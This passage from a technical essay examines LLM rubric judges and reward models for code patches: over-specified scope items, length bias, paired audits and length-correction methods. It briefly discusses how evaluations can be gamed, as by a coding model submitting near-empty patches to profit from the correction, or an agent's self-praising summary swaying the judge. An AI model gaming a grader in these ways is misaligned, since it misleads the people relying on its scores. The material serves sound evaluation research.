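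The useful failures were most often due to an edge case the patch didn't handle or a root cause it didn't fix. The unhelpful ones included failures on items that required one particular solution, duplicated another item or assumed different tests.

Because one patch can fail both useful and unhelpful items, the 46% doesn't mean that nearly half of the low-scoring patches should have scored higher. The figure also combines all four axes, so it isn't an error rate for scope items alone. GPT-5 was both the judge and the classifier, and it may have repeated some of its mistakes.

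### The inset that disappeared

One patch for the plotting library Matplotlib shows both kinds of failure. Matplotlib crashed when saving a figure with an inset (a small plot inside a larger one) if the user chose the "tight" option, which trims the margins. It was positioning the inset without a renderer, the object it needs to measure the parts of a figure.

Qwen3-32B's patch returns a box of zero size when the renderer is missing or an error occurs. This prevents the crash and passes the tests, but the layout then ignores the inset, so the saved figure no longer shows it in the right place. Matplotlib's *inset_locator.py*, as shipped in version 3.10.7, gets the missing renderer from the figure instead:

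```python
if renderer is None:
    renderer = fig._get_renderer()
```

Claude's rubric for this bug has 22 items, and the table lists the six on file change and one on runtime behavior. The results come from applying each item literally to the main change in Qwen's patch and to the two lines above. They aren't GPT-5's recorded verdicts.

| Item | Qwen3-32B's patch | Matplotlib's two lines |
|---|---|---|
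| Changes the `__call__` method to set `self.figure` | Fails | Fails |
| Keeps the fix within that method | Passes | Passes |
| Sets `self.figure` from `ax.figure` before measuring the inset | Fails | Fails |
| Doesn't change the parent class | Passes | Passes |
| Doesn't change other locator classes | Passes | Passes |
| Adds no unnecessary imports | Passes | Passes |
| Runtime: preserves the inset's position and size | Fails | Passes |

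Two of the file-change items are written for a patch that stores the figure in `self.figure`. Matplotlib's code doesn't need this, because it passes the renderer directly. The two items also largely repeat each other, so a patch that uses another approach loses points twice.

If the items had equal weights, the real fix and the one that hides the inset would tie on file change alone. The runtime item distinguishes them. The items about leaving other code alone measure scope better, although the one about the parent class is doubtful because a reasonable fix might belong in that class.

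### Items that any correct patch can satisfy

Gerek and colleagues at Faros revised the method in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. They tell the agent to write only items that any correct implementation could satisfy, and to require a particular location only if the issue does. An item might require a check "somewhere in the diff" instead of in a named function. They also hide the weights and axes from the judge so that an item's importance can't influence the verdict, but they don't measure whether this helps.

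The revised prompt still contains the older instruction to tie every item to exact paths and names. An agent that follows this older instruction closely could easily write the kind of item the new instruction is meant to prevent.

Gerek and colleagues refined their instructions with an automated search that could also discourage legitimate scope items. The search gave full credit when a passing patch scored 1 or a failing patch scored below 1. When a passing patch scored below 1, the credit equaled the score. If a working patch lost 0.1 for adding needless input validation, the rubric's credit would therefore fall by 0.1. Instructions that led the agent to omit the scope item would earn more credit, as long as failing patches still lost points on other items.

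For the validation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.4 used the rubrics to score 7,291 patches from 15 coding systems. Passing patches averaged 0.836 and failing patches 0.513. On the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, a passing patch outscored a failing one 82.6% of the time on average, counting ties as half. This rose to 83.8% when Gerek and colleagues excluded the tasks used in the search. Still, 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch.

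Ranking the 15 systems by the scores of their failed patches gave almost the same order as ranking them by success rate (correlation 0.968). In Faros' audit of thorough-looking patches, by contrast, a weaker model's failed patches scored higher than a stronger model's.

The next table shows each axis separately. The middle column gives the chance that a passing patch outscores a failing one on that axis alone, for the same task.

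| Axis | Passing patch outscores failing patch | Average score of developers' patches |
|---|---|---|
| File change | 77.3% | 0.750 |
| Spec alignment | 76.6% | 0.819 |
| Runtime | 76.0% | 0.834 |
| Integrity | 58.3% | 0.883 |

File change predicts the test result about as well as spec alignment and runtime do, so its items are informative. But they may not measure unnecessary editing, because a patch in the wrong place is also likely to fail.

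The revision doesn't seem to have removed the original fault. Developers' patches averaged 0.814 overall, close to the earlier 0.82, although the two studies used different models to write and apply the rubrics. File change was the lowest-scoring axis for 265 of the 500 developers' patches. Some of those patches may have been too broad, and GPT-5.4 may have misjudged others, so the low average can't show how many items were over-specified.

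### The advantage of resembling the developer's patch

Gerek and colleagues looked for over-specification more directly by comparing passing patches that resembled the developer's with those that didn't. They replaced names and constants with placeholders and split the added code into sequences of three tokens. They counted a patch as similar if it contained at least half of the sequences in the developer's patch. By this measure, 38% of passing patches were not similar to the developer's.

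| Passing patches | Average score | File-change score | Chance of outscoring a failing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the developer's | 0.872 | 0.793 | 87.2% |
| Written differently | 0.777 | 0.680 | 76.3% |

The gap was widest on file change. Gerek and colleagues conclude that some rubric items describe how and where the developer made the change, so patches that make it in the same way and place get extra points.

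Another possible explanation is that the patches written differently also contained more unnecessary code. This is less likely because the similarity measure counts only how much of the developer's code is present and ignores anything extra. In the `total` example, a patch that makes the exact fix and adds a needless `None` check counts as similar, while one that loops over the items directly counts as different, although it may be cleaner. But patches that solve the problem differently could also be broader in scope on average, so the 0.113 gap can't be attributed entirely to over-specification.

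Claude might also have remembered some developers' fixes, since they were public before its training. A rubric item that names the developer's file could have come from memory or from reading the repository, and there is no way to tell which from the scores. But the rubrics don't only reward resemblance to the developer's fix, because patches written differently from it still usually scored higher than failing ones.

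### What an extra edit costs

In three of the cases that Gerek and colleagues examined, the scores had little connection to the harm an extra edit did.

A scope item worked roughly as intended for a date-handling bug in the web framework Django. Thirteen systems wrote the same fix. The nine patches that changed only the expected file scored 1.0, while the four that also changed other files scored 0.909. But when Gerek and colleagues generated new rubrics for a sample of 100 tasks, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average, so a 0.09 penalty means little unless both patches are scored with the same rubric.

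A patch for Astropy, the astronomy library, lost even less of its score for a much more harmful edit. The issue asked for two methods to accept a new type of input. The patch also changed two other methods, and a stray line in one of them stopped the module from importing. The patch still scored 0.943, even though the unrequested edit had broken it completely.

On a second Django issue, the judge may have penalized extra edits too heavily. The issue asked for a new default file permission, and 12 patches made the same effective one-line change. Four rubric items depended only on that line. GPT-5.4 marked all four items as failed for one of the four patches with no other changes, and for six of the eight that also changed documentation, added a test or left a stray file. The extra files might have led the judge to misread the fix, which would make the penalty much larger than the scope item's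 weight. But with only 12 patches, the difference could be due to chance.

The same rubric gave updating the documentation and updating a test a weight of 2 each. Gerek and colleagues had told the agent to give such items a weight of 1, so their limit on rewards for extra work wasn't reliable.

### When the developer's patch sets the number of items

Gerek and colleagues use the length of the developer's patch to set a target for the number of items:

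N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

Here L is the number of lines the developer added or removed. The agent doesn't see the patch itself and can depart slightly from the target. The last column below assumes all items have equal weight.

| Lines in the developer's patch | Target number of items | Cost of failing one item |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 7 (median) | 9 | 0.111 |
| 33 | 11 | 0.091 |
| 232 (longest) | 27 | 0.037 |

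Failing one scope item therefore lowers the score about three times as much on the shortest fixes as on the longest. This may discourage sweeping patches for tiny bugs. But the penalty depends on how much code the developer wrote, not on how much unnecessary code the model added.

A developer's patch that includes unnecessary changes also raises the target. If the agent then looks for more requirements to list, it could reward work that the issue didn't need. This could be common, since Luo and colleagues' judge didn't consider most developers' patches concise.

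The length also gives the agent a hint about the size of a correct fix. This could help it write sensible scope items on a benchmark, but nobody knows the length of the right patch for a newly reported bug.

A small comparison suggests that the rule isn't essential. On 44 tasks from the documentation tool Sphinx, Gerek and colleagues also let the agent choose the number of items. Passing patches outscored failing ones 75.4% of the time, compared with 75.1% under the formula. The judge was somewhat less consistent, with repeated verdicts differing on 5.4% of items instead of 3.7%. This loss of consistency is small given that the rubric no longer depends on knowing the answer.

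### Rubrics that people have reviewed

Human review is another way to remove over-specified items. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google have Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric from the bug report and the correct fix. One developer edits the draft and another checks the changes. Gemini then uses the final version to label each patch valid or invalid.

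The researchers first tested how well people agree. Three of them wrote separate rubrics and used them to assess 52 patches that passed the tests for five bugs. Their agreement was only 0.31 on Fleiss's κ, a version of κ for more than two raters. They disagreed partly about whether to accept unnecessary changes. The researchers then wrote a shared rubric for each bug and gave these to three new raters, whose agreement was 0.66.

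Because the raters also changed, the shared rubrics may not explain all of the improvement. But the original raters also agreed more when two of them used the same rubric (κ of 0.53 to 0.84) than when each used their own (0.19 to 0.39).

Agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that a rubric is fair to alternative fixes. The paper's example rubric requires a particular kind of C++ initializer in a particular file. The file requirement usefully excludes a workaround in the test, but raters could agree perfectly while rejecting a valid fix that used another initializer.

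For the main study, developers reviewed 50 draft rubrics and changed 44, mostly by deleting material. In 31 rubrics, they removed unnecessary constraints, such as "changes must be minimal" or a requirement to add tests. In ten, they loosened items that fit the known fix too closely.

The researchers then tested the judge on 115 patches. Human raters had agreed that 44 were valid and 71 were invalid. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

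| Rubric | Valid patches accepted | Invalid patches accepted | Agreement with people (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's draft | 29 of 44 | 19 of 71 | 0.38 |
| After human review | 41 of 44 | 22 of 71 | 0.57 |

Reviewing the rubrics mostly stopped the judge from rejecting good patches, as one would expect, since the review removed over-specified items. It didn't help the judge catch bad patches. The comparison also favors the reviewed rubrics, because the human raters used them to decide which patches were valid.

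Unnecessary changes still caused 9 of the 34 disagreements among raters and 9 of the judge's 25 errors. The developers had deleted the general demand for minimal changes from some rubrics but hadn't decided how to treat a correct patch that made unnecessary changes.

Shi and colleagues propose a universal rule that any patch with unnecessary changes is invalid. The rule would make verdicts more consistent if raters agreed on which changes were unnecessary, but it would reject working patches for a single unnecessary edit.

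They also suggest having reviewers try each rubric on a varied set of patches before using it. This seems more promising for scope items. If the set included several narrow, correct fixes in different places, a reviewer could delete any item that one of them failed. The reviewer could then add unrequested changes to a copy of each fix and check whether the remaining items still penalize them.

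## Checking and correcting a judge's preference for longer patches

A well-worded scope item can still leave a judge's verdicts unchanged. The judge may already prefer narrow patches, or it may mark the longer patch as failing the item and choose that patch anyway. A developer can check whether the item changes verdicts by running the same judge on the same patches with and without it.

### An audit with two kinds of pairs

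The audit uses test pairs, where the shorter patch should win, and control pairs, where the longer one should.

1. **Collect narrow patches.** Reversals of a single injected bug are a convenient source.
2. **Make the test pairs.** Copy each patch and add one unrequested change, such as a defensive check, a rewritten loop or an extra feature. Run the tests on both versions and discard the pair if either fails. Someone should also confirm that no caller needs the addition.
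3. **Make the control pairs.** Take bugs that need changes in two places, and pair each complete patch with a copy that lacks one of them. Confirm with a test that the shorter patch fails. The size gaps should resemble those in the test pairs, or the judge could do well on both kinds by reacting to the gap.
4. **Collect the verdicts.** Show the judge every pair in both orders, once with the scope item in its rubric and once without. Nothing else in the prompt should change.
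5. **Count the reversals.** A patch wins a pair only if the judge chooses it in both orders. Any other result is a split.

The double-counting bug in `report.py` from the section on wording would make a good control, with one patch that corrects both files and another that corrects only `total`. The judge has to see `report.py`. Otherwise, the control tests the judge's access to the code instead of its preferences.

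With 100 pairs of each kind, the audit takes 800 verdicts. Suppose the test pairs give these invented results:

| Winner without the scope item | Narrow patch wins with it | Longer patch wins with it | Split with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow patch | 28 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Longer patch | 27 | 15 | 8 | 50 |
| Split | 13 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 17 | 15 | 100 |

The item changed 27 verdicts from a loss to a win for the narrow patch and one from a win to a loss. Including verdicts that changed to or from a split, the narrow patch gained 40 wins and lost 2.

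Some verdicts would have changed even without the scope item. When Zhao and colleagues gave judges identical prompts twice, GPT repeated its verdict on code repairs 92.6% of the time and Qwen3-4B 91.4%, but Qwen2.5-Coder-3B only 65.8%. An audit of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could find dozens of changed verdicts even if the scope item had no effect.

Chance should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so the imbalance matters more than the total. McNemar's test measures it:

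χ² = (|gained − lost| − 1)² / (gained + lost)

Here the result is 37²/42, or 32.6, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test is valid only if every pair stays in the count. Rerunning just the pairs that the judge got wrong would make almost any rubric look helpful, because chance could then only raise the judge's accuracy.

The control pairs can change which wording looks best. The table adds a second invented wording and a judge that always picks the shorter patch.

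| Rubric or judge | Test pairs won by the narrow patch | Control pairs won by the complete patch |
|---|---|---|
| No scope item | 30 | 88 |
| "The patch is minimal" | 81 | 54 |
| Every change is requested or needed for a correct fix | 68 | 85 |
| Always picks the shorter patch | 100 | 0 |

The wording "minimal" often makes the judge choose an incomplete fix in the control pairs, although it looks better on the test pairs alone. With the other wording, the judge chooses the complete patch in only three fewer control pairs. If the complete patch gained two wins and lost five, the difference could easily be chance, but a true loss of up to about eight points would also fit the data. A developer who cares about losses that small needs several hundred control pairs.

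Some reward models already lean too far toward short answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a wordier correct one of about 477. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often at either length. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy, sometimes choosing the shorter, incorrect answer instead.

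### Telling the judge to ignore length

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to disregard length, but there is little evidence on whether this works. Mittal and colleagues included this instruction in every judge's prompt, and several judges still overvalued explanations in chat. Because they tested no judge without the instruction, their results don't show whether the bias would have been worse without it. None of the strategies Soumik describes includes such an instruction. Soumik recommends telling judges to disregard formatting, but didn't test that.

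For patches, the sentence could also work against the scope item, because a judge that takes it literally might disregard the 60 lines GPT-5.4 added to a one-line fix. It would be safer to tell the judge that extra code earns no credit by itself and that unneeded changes count against a patch. The audit can test this wording as another version of the rubric.

### Prompting strategies and what they improved

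Soumik measured how often five judges agreed with people on 400 pairs of chat answers when using different judging strategies. These included a five-part rubric, step-by-step reasoning, and judging each pair in both orders, with a tie if the verdicts differed. Another strategy combined all three.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
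| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Five of the 20 gains were significant at the 5% level before correction. With 20 comparisons, about one would appear significant by chance, so Soumik applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The paper gives the number of surviving gains as three in some places and two in others. The published p-values suggest that this is because the count depends on the test used. Claude with the combined strategy, Gemini Flash with the combined strategy, and Claude with reasoning all survive in a regression analysis, but Claude with reasoning does not survive under McNemar's test.

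In all three cases, the judge also shifted toward longer answers. The combined strategy is the elaborate prompt from the earlier section on length, where it had this effect. Reasoning alone moved Claude's bias score from −0.12 to +0.06. No strategy reduced the preference for length in every judge. Agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to whether a strategy would help with over-editing.

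Part of Gemini Flash's gain may also come from ties. People labeled 97 of the 400 pairs as ties. Flash labeled 17 of them as ties with the plain prompt and 65 with the combined strategy. Extra ties wouldn't help in the audit, where every pair has a right answer.

Soumik's second benchmark, LLMBar, is closer to the audit because one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Judging in both orders lowered agreement for all five models, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because the benchmark always counts a tie as wrong. Reasoning raised Claude's agreement from 74.0% to 87.0%, and the gain held after correction. Reasoning is probably the most promising of these strategies for patches, but its tendency to favor longer answers makes the test pairs essential.

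### Notes that push a judge toward one answer

Zhao and colleagues tested other notes besides those that called an answer detailed or refined, and the results are a reason to interpret such gains cautiously. The table shows how often two judges chose the correct repair.

| Note about the first answer | GPT, first answer correct | Qwen3-4B, first answer correct | Qwen3-4B, first answer incorrect |
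|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 91.4% | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| Has a confident tone | 92.1% | 83.6% | 73.8% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 87.7% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| 90% of developers preferred this style | 78.3% | 69.8% | 84.3% |
| Includes rich formatting and trivia | 76.8% | 68.3% | 80.9% |

The first three notes reduce Qwen's accuracy when they describe the wrong answer. This suggests that they don't improve GPT's judgment, although GPT's results alone might give that impression.

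Consistency can be misleading in the same way. With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its verdicts on code repairs 87.1% of the time, up from 65.8%. But when the note described the incorrect repair, the judge's accuracy fell from 49.3% to 12.7%.

A coding agent's summary of its own work could act like one of these notes, for example if the agent calls its patch careful or complete. Removing such summaries from the judge's input is an easy precaution. An audit should also leave them out so that the two patches in a pair differ only in their code.

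### Subtracting the effect of length

If prompts don't remove a bias, a developer can try to correct the results afterwards. The standard method comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, using GPT-4 as the judge. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the verdicts:

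P(model's answer wins) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(D/s) + ψ × γ)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, D is the difference in answer length, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function limits the influence of very large differences. φ is the effect of length, and ψ × γ adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting D to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

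Suppose θ is 0.1, φ is 0.6, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The model's chance of winning is σ(0.1 + 0.6 × 0.76), or 64%. Without the length term, it is σ(0.1), or 52%.

The correction worked well for chat. When GPT-4 was asked to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

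The same correction could hide over-editing when applied to patches. Suppose a model fixes bugs as well as the baseline but always adds needless code, and the judge rightly penalizes it. If θ is 0 and φ is −1, a patch one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 32% of the time. The correction removes this penalty as a length effect and raises the win rate to 50%, as if the model had written narrow patches.

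The estimate would also be unreliable for a model that always over-edits, because there would be no narrow patches from which to infer how it would do without the extra code. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* needs both long and short answers from every model, but AlpacaEval doesn't check for them.

A model can also exploit the correction by giving very short answers. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ lowered it to 12.2%. A coding model that submits a nearly empty patch whenever it can't fix a bug might benefit similarly.

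### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues argue that preventing length from affecting the verdict is better than correcting for it later. They had GPT-4 write reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band. The table shows win rates for three kinds of GPT-4 answers.

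| Answers | People, usual reference | Judge, usual reference | Judge, corrected by regression | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With matched references, the judge came within about one point of people's choices. Hu and colleagues also criticize the regression for missing people's choices by up to 24 points, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because the regression estimates results at equal length, while the people were comparing answers of unequal length. Measured against people's choices with matched references, the regression misses by 2 to 10 points, which is still worse than matching.

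Matching is hard to apply to patches, though. For a 60-line patch to a one-line bug, someone would have to pad the reference to 60 lines. The judge would then compare two over-edits, and the patch's main fault would no longer count against it. With wide bands, a one-line fix and a ten-line fix could fall in the same band, so matching would not address the two or three needless lines typical of Zhu and colleagues' short functions.

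Matching patches by length would be more useful as an addition to the audit. For example, one patch could add six lines that the fix needs, and the other could make an incomplete fix and add six lines that it doesn't need. Since both are the same length, a judge can't pick the better patch by preferring short or long ones.

### Removing length from inside a reward model

Fein and colleagues warn that corrections fitted across many prompts may not work when a reward model has to choose among several answers to one prompt, which is how a developer would use it to select patches. They instead change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes from an answer before giving a score. They average the activations for wordy correct answers and for concise ones, and the difference gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from the activations h for every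 new answer:

h_new = h − (p · h)p

In a test of this method on chat instructions, with 64 answers to choose from for each, the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On math problems, also with 64 answers each, it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct choices rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on a general benchmark dropped from 70.1% to 69.3%.

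The method requires access to the model's activations, so a developer can't use it with a judge available only through a company's API. It could also cause the same problem as the regression. If the direction was computed from narrow patches and padded copies of them, removing it might erase information the judge uses to recognize unneeded code.

### Measuring size separately from need

All of these corrections treat length as irrelevant to quality, but for patches it is partly relevant, and the right length depends on the bug. A 30-line patch may be excessive for one bug and incomplete for another.

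One improvement is to replace D in the regression with excess edit distance, which measures a patch's size against the reference patch. A 30-line patch for a bug that needs 30 lines would then have no excess. This works for benchmarks and training data, but not for newly reported bugs, which have no reference patch. The regression would also still remove the penalty for needless code, because that code is part of the excess.

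A program can measure a patch's excess edit distance, E, without a judge. Zhu and colleagues used this measure in a reinforcement learning reward. A repair that fails the tests gets −0.2, and one that passes gets 0.1 − E.

| Repair of `total` | E | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference patch | 0 | 0.10 |
| Same fix with a `None` check | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Any repair that fails the tests | Not used | −0.20 |
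| A working rewrite (invented) | 0.35 | −0.25 |

The preference for small edits carried over to real Java bugs. On these bugs, training reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's average excess from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate fell only from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074 and the pass rate from 14.9% to 14.5%.

The weakness of this reward is that it scores a working repair with an E above 0.3 lower than a broken one, even if the working repair is a valid alternative fix. A program can measure how much code changed, but not whether the change was worthwhile.

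A judge could supply that missing part. A program would first undo each change in turn and rerun the tests, as the Microsoft researchers did with agents' patches. The judge would look only at changes whose removal makes no test fail and say what would go wrong without each one. The program would then add up the size of the changes that the judge considered unneeded. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a similar metric for prose, ConCISE, which shortens an answer in several ways and has a model check whether the meaning is preserved.

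This division of work is a proposal, and the judge would need the same audit because it could still approve needless code one piece at a time. But it would no longer have to weigh a patch's overall size. In the larger patch for `total`, the program would find that removing the `- 1` is necessary and send the `None` check to the judge. The patch has seven unneeded tokens if no caller passes `None` and zero if one does, though its size doesn't change.
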